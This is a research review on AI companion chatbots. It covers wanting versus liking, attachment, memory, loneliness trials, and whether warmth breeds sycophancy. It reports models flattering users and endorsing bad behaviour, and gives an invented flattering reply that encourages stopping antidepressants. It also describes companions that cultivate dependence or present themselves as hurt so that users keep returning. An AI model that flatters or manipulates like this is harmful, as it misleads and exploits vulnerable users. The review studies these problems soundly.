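The idea that people can want a thing more while liking it less comes from addiction research. Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe how they arrived at it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. In the 1980s, most scientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. But rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine in the relevant areas still liked sweet tastes, licking their lips when researchers put something sweet in their mouths, even though they no longer wanted food and would not go and get it for themselves. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food harder but showed no more pleasure in eating it.

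From this, Robinson and Berridge developed a theory of addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-react to anything associated with the drug, so the urge to take it grows even if the pleasure doesn't. Most people who try a drug never reach this stage. Even with heroin, only 25–40% of people who try it become addicted.

Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split in individual participants. For each person, they fitted one trend line to ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and another to weekly reports of sadness, their measure of wanting. They then grouped people by whether each line went up or down.

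| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing early signs of dependency. They express how much relationship-seeking behaviour adds to that risk as the *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed and comparison groups.

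Among users of relationship-seeking models, about 43 more people in every 1,000 had the profile than among users of relationship-avoiding models, or one extra person in 23. The difference was about 91 per 1,000, or one in 11, between people who talked about feelings with a relationship-seeking model and people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

The profile probably includes many people who were not forming a dependency. The published odds ratios imply that about 21% of people with the relationship-avoiding models fitted it, against about 25% of those with relationship-seeking ones. If a fifth of the people who spent a month with a deliberately cold chatbot were forming a dependency, almost any chatbot would be dangerous. The main analysis counts only whether each line rises or falls, not how steeply, so a participant who got slightly bored and was slightly sorry when the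 study ended would qualify. The statistical support for the figure of 23 is also modest, since chance alone would produce a difference that large in the predicted direction about one time in 40.

"Wanting" also means something different here than in addiction research. Robinson and Berridge use it to mean an urge that cues trigger, which a person may not be aware of. They describe cocaine users who kept pressing the button for a very weak dose while insisting that both buttons gave a placebo. Sadness that something has ended is a different feeling, which people also have at the end of a holiday. The trial also scheduled every conversation, so it could not show whether anyone felt driven to open the chatbot at other times.

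Some descriptions of the trial overstate its results. The summary of *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk from the AI Security Institute (Gausen, 2025), mentions "addiction-like patterns". According to the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Researchers who study problematic use look for loss of control, neglect of other priorities, and continued use despite real harm. Kirk and colleagues did not test their participants for these. In their own paper, they say displacement of healthier activities may describe their results better than addiction does, but they warn that vulnerable users could suffer worse effects than a general sample shows.

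### Is the bond a true attachment?

Psychologists who study attachment usually look for four signs of it: closeness, comfort, distress at separation and a *secure base*. A person has a secure base when the bond gives them enough security to do things independently. Attachment theory began with infants and their carers, and researchers later extended it to adult relationships.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion chatbots show all four. Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. On Reddit, Replika users expressed more sadness and loss after the company removed erotic role play than ChatGPT users did after the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more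 than any other technology they were asked about. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a beloved pet.

De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine features that other attachments offer only in part. An AI companion replies at any hour and nearly always approves, whereas a celebrity does not reply, a friend is sometimes busy or critical, and a pet cannot discuss your problems.

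He adds a second mechanism that could explain why people stay with a companion even when they get little from it. Humans want to give care as well as receive it, so when a companion presents itself as lonely or hurt, a user may feel responsible for it and find leaving unkind. He predicts that such appeals will work best on people who are already attached, and that feeling responsible for the AI will help explain why some users withdraw from other people. Nobody has confirmed either prediction yet, though steering vectors would be a convenient way to test the first.

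Other psychologists think the word "attachment" is premature. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies. They found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or behavioural addiction. They think researchers often use these terms for what may be ordinary companionship or habit.

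The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because De Freitas himself says the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. His examples also come from different groups of users, so they do not show that the same people meet all four criteria. There is good evidence that some users seek closeness and grieve when they lose it, but little evidence that the bond helps them live more independently, which would best distinguish a healthy attachment from a dependency. The widower who sees his old colleagues again has something like a secure base in his chatbot and the student who has stopped answering friends does not, but none of the attachment measures in the Kirk trial would distinguish between them.

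### Memory matters less than repetition

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations had little effect. Participants noticed the difference, rating how well the AI remembered those conversations at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 without memory. Yet memory did not make the AI more likeable or engaging, and it had no effect on emotional or social health. It did move people about 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend. Even without memory, relationship-seeking models seemed 13 points more personalised, so a friendly manner can give the impression that an AI knows the user.

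Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested personalisation more directly at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking an AI for advice about their relationships. One group's AI had summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a survey, and a third group's had neither. People felt closer to the AI with each session and described their conversations as deeper and more intimate over time, but neither increase differed between the groups.

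Memory may still have had subtler effects. The number of personal details in the transcripts rose faster in the group whose AI had memory, although those participants did not report being more open. In a final task, they also accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions, but not more of its impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues treat these results as exploratory, and the study measured so many outcomes that one or two could be due to chance. Every group talked to an AI each day, so the rise in closeness could come from the conversations or from getting used to the study.

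Smaller studies suggest that people do appreciate an AI that remembers them. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, participants whose chatbot remembered their bodily measurements found it more personal, and some in the control group wanted the same feature. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a 14-day test of a companion agent, memory also made the support feel more personal. Participants rated the agent slightly more helpful in the second week than in the first but did not use it more often, which suggests that people can value an AI that remembers them without wanting more of it.

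Legal limits on memory may therefore do less to prevent attachment than their supporters expect. But four weeks of summaries are a poor approximation of two years of conversations with a companion, and nobody has run a trial that long.

### What would settle the question

The conditions of the Kirk trial were very different from ordinary companion use. Participants had short, paid, scheduled text conversations with a model far smaller than the leading systems of its day. The effects could be stronger in ordinary use, where people may talk for hours to a more capable AI with a voice, or weaker, because users can quit whenever they get bored.

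A more decisive trial would recruit people who already turn to AI for company and include safeguards for anyone who became distressed. It would randomly assign participants to a relationship-seeking AI, an equally warm AI that claimed no feelings or life of its own, or no AI. The two AIs would be equally flattering. People would use the AI as much as they liked for at least six months, and their pay would not depend on how much they used it. The researchers would record how often people came back unprompted, whether they tried and failed to cut down, how much they enjoyed using the AI, and how their sleep, mood and friendships changed.

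If people returned more often to the relationship-seeking AI than to the warm one, but enjoyed it no more and ended up no better off, that would be a strong case against relationship-seeking behaviour in particular. If they returned to both equally often, warmth or personal conversation would be the more likely cause, and banning AI from claiming to have feelings would achieve little. If the extra use faded as the novelty wore off, or left people better off than having no AI, those who would leave the choice to adults would have the stronger argument.

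## Do supportive chatbots relieve loneliness, or draw people away from each other?

Loneliness is the distress people feel when they have less company, or less close company, than they want. People who live with others can therefore be lonely, and not everyone who lives alone is. The trial by Kirk and colleagues could not show whether AI relieves loneliness, because everyone in it talked to an AI. To find out, researchers have to compare using a chatbot with doing something else, such as talking to a person, writing in a diary or spending the evening as usual.

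People feel less lonely just after talking to a supportive chatbot, but there is little evidence that the relief builds up over weeks. In two fairly large trials, people who used AI more ended up lonelier than people who used it less.

### Relief after a conversation

The main experiments on short-term relief are in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one, people recruited online spent 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 just before and just after. It fell by 6.8 points among those who talked to the AI and by 7.1 among those who talked to a person, both small effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points among those who watched YouTube and rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing.

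The comparison with a person is less impressive than it sounds, because the person was a stranger from the same website whom nobody had asked to be supportive. The evidence for the paper's other conclusion, that AI companions work better than YouTube, is weak. Only 37 people watched videos, and the fall in their loneliness narrowly missed statistical significance, so the difference between them and Jessie's users could easily be chance. Still, Jessie's users felt less lonely afterwards than they had expected. On a second scale, they predicted a loneliness score of 44 before the conversation and reported 34 after it.

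De Freitas and colleagues attribute the relief mainly to *feeling heard*, the sense that someone has understood what you said and received it with attention, empathy and respect. They tested this with 1,381 people and three chatbots built on GPT-4. One, Jessie, was told to be caring and friendly. Another would help with any topic, but formally and without emotional responses. The last could only do arithmetic, unit conversions and grammar.

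Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the formal assistant, and did not change with the most limited bot. Ratings of feeling heard followed the same order (71, 25 and 12 out of 100) and statistically accounted for most of Jessie's advantage.

This is good evidence that a warm style relieves loneliness for a short time. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard caused the relief, because participants rated how heard and how lonely they felt at the same time, and a pleasant chat could have improved both ratings. The chatbots also differed in more than tone. Jessie had a human name and appeared to be "writing" its replies, while the formal assistant displayed a message about processing a request.

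In a further experiment, 314 people talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. One participant wrote that it felt amazing to have "someone (or something...I guess?) listen". Loneliness among Jessie's users averaged 36.6 before the day's conversation and 30.7 after it.

But the relief seems to have worn off by the next day. In the group without a chatbot, average loneliness was between 33 and 37 on the three days for which the main text gives figures. Jessie's users therefore began each conversation about as lonely as people who had never used it. Both groups became slightly less lonely over the week, at similar rates, perhaps because the daily questions about their feelings seemed caring.

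### Feeling better without becoming less lonely

In a University of British Columbia (UBC) trial, Li (2025), *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-year student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a brief journal entry each day. After two weeks, only the students who texted a peer had become less lonely, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in each of the other two groups.

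The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, and its messages showed more empathy than the students' messages did. Students were also in a less negative mood after texting Sam than after writing in the journal. A chatbot can evidently express care better than a person and improve someone's mood without making them less lonely two weeks later. This suggests that feeling heard explains the short-term relief better than it explains lasting loneliness.

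Li suspects that the missing element was the chance to give something back, as Turkle's argument about reciprocity would predict. Students did respond with more empathy to each other than to Sam.

Another, simpler explanation is that a student who texts a classmate for two weeks gains an acquaintance. The pairs in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) had met briefly in person before they started texting, and a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end. Unlike a chatbot, a classmate can invite you to a study group. These students had a little more companionship than before, and the loneliness questionnaire measures whether people lack it.

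The trial is less informative about people who have nobody to text. Petrova notes that most of the students were not severely lonely at the start. The study's senior author, the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, says that students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions could still be valuable to someone more isolated, such as an elderly person. With roughly 100 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it does not rule out a modest benefit or harm from Sam.

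*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of people who already use AI socially. It sorted 467 of them into five groups, from those who treated the AI mostly as a useful object to those who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness.

### Does AI use make people lonelier?

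A single survey that finds lonely people using chatbots cannot show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Dunn and her colleague Dunigan Folk tried to find out in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, then looked at whether changes in chatbot use came before or after changes in loneliness.

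The answer depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots felt lonelier four months later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling significantly less connected.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbots affect people's passing feelings more than their stable view of their social lives. That may be right, but a single question is also a noisier measure than a full questionnaire, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. Even if loneliness clearly rose after chatbot use, that would not prove the chatbot caused it. A woman whose marriage is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in March and be much lonelier by July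 because of the marriage.

The 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab got closer to an answer because it randomly assigned people to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, and to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. All 981 participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. None of these conditions made a significant difference to loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

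Like the link between heavy use and dependence, this does not prove that the extra use did harm, because participants chose how long to talk. Adjusting for how lonely they were on the first day does not rule out later causes. For example, a man who loses his job in the second week may both talk to ChatGPT more and become lonelier.

The result for the assigned conditions does not have this weakness. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial compared ways of using it and could not show whether people would have been better off without it.

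Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on with their lives as usual. By the end, people in the AI group were lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the others, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that those in the AI group spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they enjoyed the conversations.

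This randomised comparison is the best evidence so far that talking to an AI can make people lonelier, but the harm may be small. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically clear result could still be too small for most people to notice.

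The cause of the harm is also unclear. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination in some cases, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. If so, the cause might be the instruction to discuss personal matters every day, and a nightly diary of worries might have a similar effect. Kirk and colleagues also found slightly worse emotional health after a month of talking about feelings than after a month of debating policy. Alternatively, people may get less out of confiding in an AI when someone else has told them to do it.

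### Displacement without warmth

The French participants ate alone more often, which suggests displacement. Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. People in the two-week group became slightly less lonely, saw others in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations), and felt they had more social support. The difference between the groups in how many people they interacted with each day grew over the two weeks. The two-week group did not spend significantly more or less time working.

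Few of these people had been using ChatGPT mainly for company, and about 84% said they used it most often for productivity. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or conversation that they would otherwise have got from an AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Practical help like this is hardly emotional support, but asking for it may lead to more time with other people.

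A chatbot may therefore displace human contact without being warm. An impersonal assistant could still leave a man lonelier if it answers the questions he used to ask his brother. Limits on chatbots' relationship-seeking behaviour would not prevent this.

How much AI assistants contribute to loneliness in this way is very uncertain. The published figures are consistent with a true effect anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.2 standard deviations. About 26% of the one-day group, who could earn only $5.71 for abstaining, left before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn $80. An analysis that adjusted for the uneven dropout gave similar results. People who knew they were giving up AI may also have made a point of seeing friends.

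Some of the benefit may have come from less time on screens, since 9% of answers mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Zhao and colleagues point out that people who give up social media can also end up spending more time with others offline. Their trial had no group that gave up something else, such as YouTube, so we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to AI.

Among the 442 people who answered two weeks after the trial, those who had gone without AI for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. By then, ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in how much the groups used it. If the effect is real, people may have kept some of the social habits they formed during the trial. The original reduction in loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they had been using ChatGPT.

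The evidence on companion chatbots covers a longer period but is much weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and heard back from 439 about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey used them more for companionship at the second. At the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

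Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for displacement. But they measured engagement, time with other people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so people who already had less company may have talked to chatbots more. The estimated indirect effects through time with other people were also very small, about 0.02 standard deviations, and earlier engagement had no direct link to later wellbeing.

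The 743 people who did not answer the second survey could bias the results. The results overstate the harm if many of them had made friends and lost interest in Character.AI, and understate it if many had become too withdrawn to answer surveys. Of those who did answer, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, so the follow-up was not limited to its most devoted users.

AI can also bring people together. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and her colleagues asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. An assistant that helps someone work out how to apologise to a friend affects the friendship differently from one that hears a complaint instead of the friend.

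### Choosing whom to confide in

Displacement can also happen gradually, as people change whom they prefer to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people often start confiding in AI by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry she is with her manager and gets a sympathetic answer. Next time, she may go to the AI first. This can be a form of *path dependence*, in which an earlier choice makes a similar choice more likely later. Friends are sometimes asleep, busy or distracted, so turning to them may come to seem like more trouble as she gets used to a listener that is always available.

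Their main evidence is from the 28-day OpenAI–MIT trial. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could choose both, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
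| Participant's choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

These are large shifts for a few minutes of conversation a day. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics, which suggests that getting used to ChatGPT was not the cause. But even after a month of personal conversations, far more people would choose a human than an AI.

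However, people assigned to personal topics were already 11 percentage points more willing to choose AI at the start than those assigned to non-personal topics. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference between groups of about 330 people. Dropout may have contributed, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, and people who disliked discussing personal matters with ChatGPT may have been quicker to leave the group that had to do it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, but the preferences of those who stayed may also have shifted toward AI more easily.

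In the same trial, people's preferences changed, but the assigned topic made no significant difference to how much time they spent with others. A month may be too short for the new preference to affect people's social lives, or they may have started confiding in an AI while still confiding in the same people.

The laboratory experiments by Shi and colleagues help explain why preferences change. People rated support from an AI above support from a human stranger only if they had chosen the AI. The AI's replies scored as equally empathetic in an automated check whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference was in how people received them. Studies in which AI support outscores human support may therefore not apply to people who wanted to talk to a person. Choice may also have mattered in the French trial, in which the researchers asked people to confide in an AI whether or not they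 wanted to.

Conversations with people changed preferences too. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had just talked to a person. Fear of judgement was one of the main reasons people gave for avoiding human listeners, but after talking to a stranger for five minutes, they rated human listeners as much less judgemental than they had before. Path dependence might therefore favour human contact if an AI encouraged its users to try talking to someone. The effect could be stronger with friends than with strangers, but nobody in these experiments talked to a friend.

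### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each trial compared.

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | AI companion, a person, YouTube or nothing | Fell about as much with the AI as with a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 7 days | AI companion or only a daily survey | Fell just after each AI conversation |
| UBC | 14 days | Chatbot, peer or journal | Fell only with the peer |
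| OpenAI–MIT | 28 days | Different ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Daily personal AI conversations or life as usual | Rose with the conversations |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days | No AI for two weeks or for one day | Fell more with the longer break |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what researchers compared the chatbot with. A chatbot does well compared with 15 minutes of doing nothing, but badly compared with a new acquaintance. The OpenAI–MIT trial found no effect, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues found none on emotional health. Neither result contradicts the harm found in the French trial, because everyone in the OpenAI–MIT and Kirk trials used AI.

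The results also depend on how long a study runs and when it asks about loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they were within minutes of a conversation, while the French and UBC researchers asked at the end of several weeks. Both sets of results can be true of the same person. A man who talks to a chatbot on Thursday evenings instead of phoning his sister may feel better each time and still be lonelier by the end of the month, because he has skipped four calls with her.

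How much people use a chatbot explains less than one might expect. The French researchers asked for only one personal conversation a day, and in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the benefit of giving up AI was unrelated to how many minutes people normally used it. In the week-long experiment with Jessie, people who sent more messages felt slightly more relief. Heavy users did worse in the OpenAI–MIT trial, but they chose how much to use the chatbot. These results give little support for a fixed daily time limit, and it may be more useful to ask what the conversations replace.

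Differences in how chatbots affect different people are the hardest to assess. Most participants in these trials had other people they could see, and AI can only displace company that someone would otherwise have had. The woman with dementia in Bloom's example, whom nobody visits, would have very little company to lose. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but are a poor replacement for better food.

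Some evidence counts against this hopeful view of isolated users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that, in a study of AI companion users, people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI had lower wellbeing. The title overstates this correlation, since people with few friends might well have turned to AI because they were already unhappy. The Association for Psychological Science says it remains unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

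### The missing trial

None of these trials followed severely isolated people for months and compared a chatbot with human company that a public service could realistically provide. Such a comparison is feasible. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme that reduced loneliness by having trained callers phone people two to five times a week for about ten minutes.

A good trial would recruit people who often go for days without a proper conversation. It would randomly assign them to a warm chatbot, an equally warm chatbot that also helped them contact other people, regular calls from a trained person, or only the services they already had. It would run for a year, and participants could use the chatbots as much or as little as they liked. The researchers would ask about loneliness at random times, so that they did not mostly measure relief just after a conversation. They would also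 count visits, phone calls and shared meals, and keep following anyone who stopped using a chatbot.

Even if the phone calls worked best, a council with too few callers would still have to decide whether to offer the warm chatbot to everyone on the waiting list. The most useful comparison for that decision is between the warm chatbot and the services people already had. Testing the second chatbot would show whether an AI can relieve loneliness by helping people find other company.

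## Can an AI be warm without flattering?

An AI can be warm without flattering, but developers don't get this by default. When researchers trained older models to be warmer, the models made more mistakes, especially with users who were sad. Models released in 2026 still often give in to users, though good instructions can reduce this a lot without making the models cold.

### Encouragement and flattery

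Suppose a man writes to an AI, "I can't stop crying. I've taken these antidepressants for ten days and nothing has changed, so they obviously don't work on me. I'm stopping tonight." His distress is real, but he is wrong to conclude after ten days that the drugs don't work on him, because antidepressants often take several weeks to help. Anyone who wants to stop taking them should talk to a doctor or pharmacist first. Here are three invented replies.

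| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Flattering | "You know your body better than any doctor. If they were going to work, you'd feel it by now. Stopping takes courage." |
| Cold | "Your conclusion is incorrect. Antidepressants commonly take several weeks to work. Consult your doctor before stopping." |
| Encouraging | "You've kept taking them while feeling this low, and it's discouraging to see no change. Ten days is too early to tell, though, because they often take several weeks. Please talk to your doctor or a pharmacist before you stop, and do it today if you're feeling worse. Shall we work out what to say?" |

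Encouragement supports the person while staying honest about the facts. The encouraging reply praises the man for continuing to take the tablets. The flattering reply praises his mistaken conclusion, which might lead him to abandon a treatment that would have helped.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, break this distinction into ten rules for judging a whole conversation. Several apply to what the man might say next. If he answers, "I just need you on my side," he has given no new reason, so the AI should stay kind and keep its answer. If he says that his doctor rang this morning and told him to stop, the AI should change its answer. The AI should also recognise his distress but not exaggerate it by, for instance, calling him traumatised. It can advise him firmly, but it shouldn't make further help conditional on a promise to take tonight's tablet.

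Pulipaka and colleagues score sycophancy and coldness separately because some earlier tests could count any acknowledgement of a user's feelings as sycophancy. Training a model to pass such a test might make its replies cold.

### Training for warmth made models less accurate

The best-known evidence that warmth and honesty conflict is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies sound warmer without changing the meaning or facts. They then gave five existing models, ranging in size from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, extra training on the new replies, a process called *fine-tuning*.

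Each model answered the same questions before and after it was trained to be warmer. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. The warm models did worse on all four tasks.

| Type of question | Rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
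| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) found that warmth training raised errors by 7.4 points on average, though the paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points. One example is a question about whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might call it fascinating that coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

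The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user was sad and shrank to 5.2 points when the user deferred to the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The researchers also tested questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. The man with the antidepressants is close to the worst case because he is sad, mistaken and asking about medicine.

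Extra training can damage a model whatever the examples contain, so Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran several checks. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the gap.

In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned the three largest models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The researchers also instructed models to be warm, without any extra training. This reduced accuracy too, but the losses were smaller and less consistent.

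The cold models are good evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors, at least in larger models. But the cold replies were also direct and concise, which might help a model get facts right for reasons unrelated to warmth. A better comparison would have used the original conversations with their tone unchanged.

### Is the trade-off built in?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, made that comparison with three small models. Fine-tuning made the models worse even when the researchers kept the original tone. Llama's score fell 14 points on mathematics and 9 on common misconceptions. On the trivia, misconception and medical questions that both papers used, the warm versions did no worse on average than the versions with the original tone. The researchers mainly blame a mismatch between chatty training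 examples and factual tests.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The *Nature* study found a loss of general knowledge only in the smallest model, and it did not include cold training for the two smallest models. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations. Heavy training on casual chat may therefore harm small models whatever the tone, while warmth itself does some harm in larger ones. The comparison by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also left out cases where a sad user suggests a wrong answer, which is where warmth did some of the most damage in the *Nature* study.

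Some of the researchers' own results are evidence against making a model warm all the time. When they chose training examples closer to the tests, the warm models lost little factual knowledge. But scores fell by 9 to 23 points in all three models on a test of whether pressure makes a model contradict what it otherwise says is true. All three did better when the researchers matched the tone to the situation: direct for mathematics, firm for users who wanted agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

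This wouldn't yet help the man with the antidepressants, whose message is about both medicine and his feelings. In a further test, the researchers put factual questions inside emotional messages. Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29% even without extra training, and the model sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering.

All five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight much newer ones, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a simulated user who sent five messages and kept pressing for agreement or support. With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios that tested for it. Seven of the eight were rarely cold. The exception, Grok 4.6, was the least sycophantic and by far the coldest. Nearly all the sycophancy came after the first reply, so single-question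 tests would miss most of it.

The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. They also wrote balanced instructions for four models, telling them to be just as firm about facts and to show warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. The table gives the results for two of these four models.

| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
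| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra, balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The balanced instructions cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models and made none of them colder. A developer can therefore make today's models much more honest without giving up warmth. But all four models were still more sycophantic than when they put accuracy first. Warmth may bring some sycophancy that instructions cannot remove, or better instructions may exist.

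These percentages may not hold outside the study. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the balanced instructions by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere. They also favoured scenarios that one of the eight models had already failed, so the models probably flatter less often in everyday use.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest two reasons warmth and agreement tend to go together. People often soften or hide the truth to be kind, and models learn from what people write. People who rate replies may also reward warmth over correctness. Both reasons concern what models learn from, so training them on different examples, such as replies from skilled therapists who disagree kindly, might weaken the link, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

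### Flattery distorts judgement in any tone

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) looked at advice about personal conflicts. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other Reddit users thought the poster had behaved badly. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

The endorsement is often hard to spot. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) quotes a model's answer to a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

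Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI ended up more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

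Another experiment tested flattery and warmth separately. Participants read replies that were either sycophantic or critical, in a tone that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The sycophantic replies distorted people's judgement in both tones, and the tone made no significant difference. As Lee told Fortune (2026), "it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions". Making a chatbot sound less friendly would therefore not solve the problem. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not protect them either, although they trusted the advice less.

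These experiments compared an approving AI with a critical one and did not include a neutral one, so some of the difference may come from the critical AI making people more willing to apologise.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

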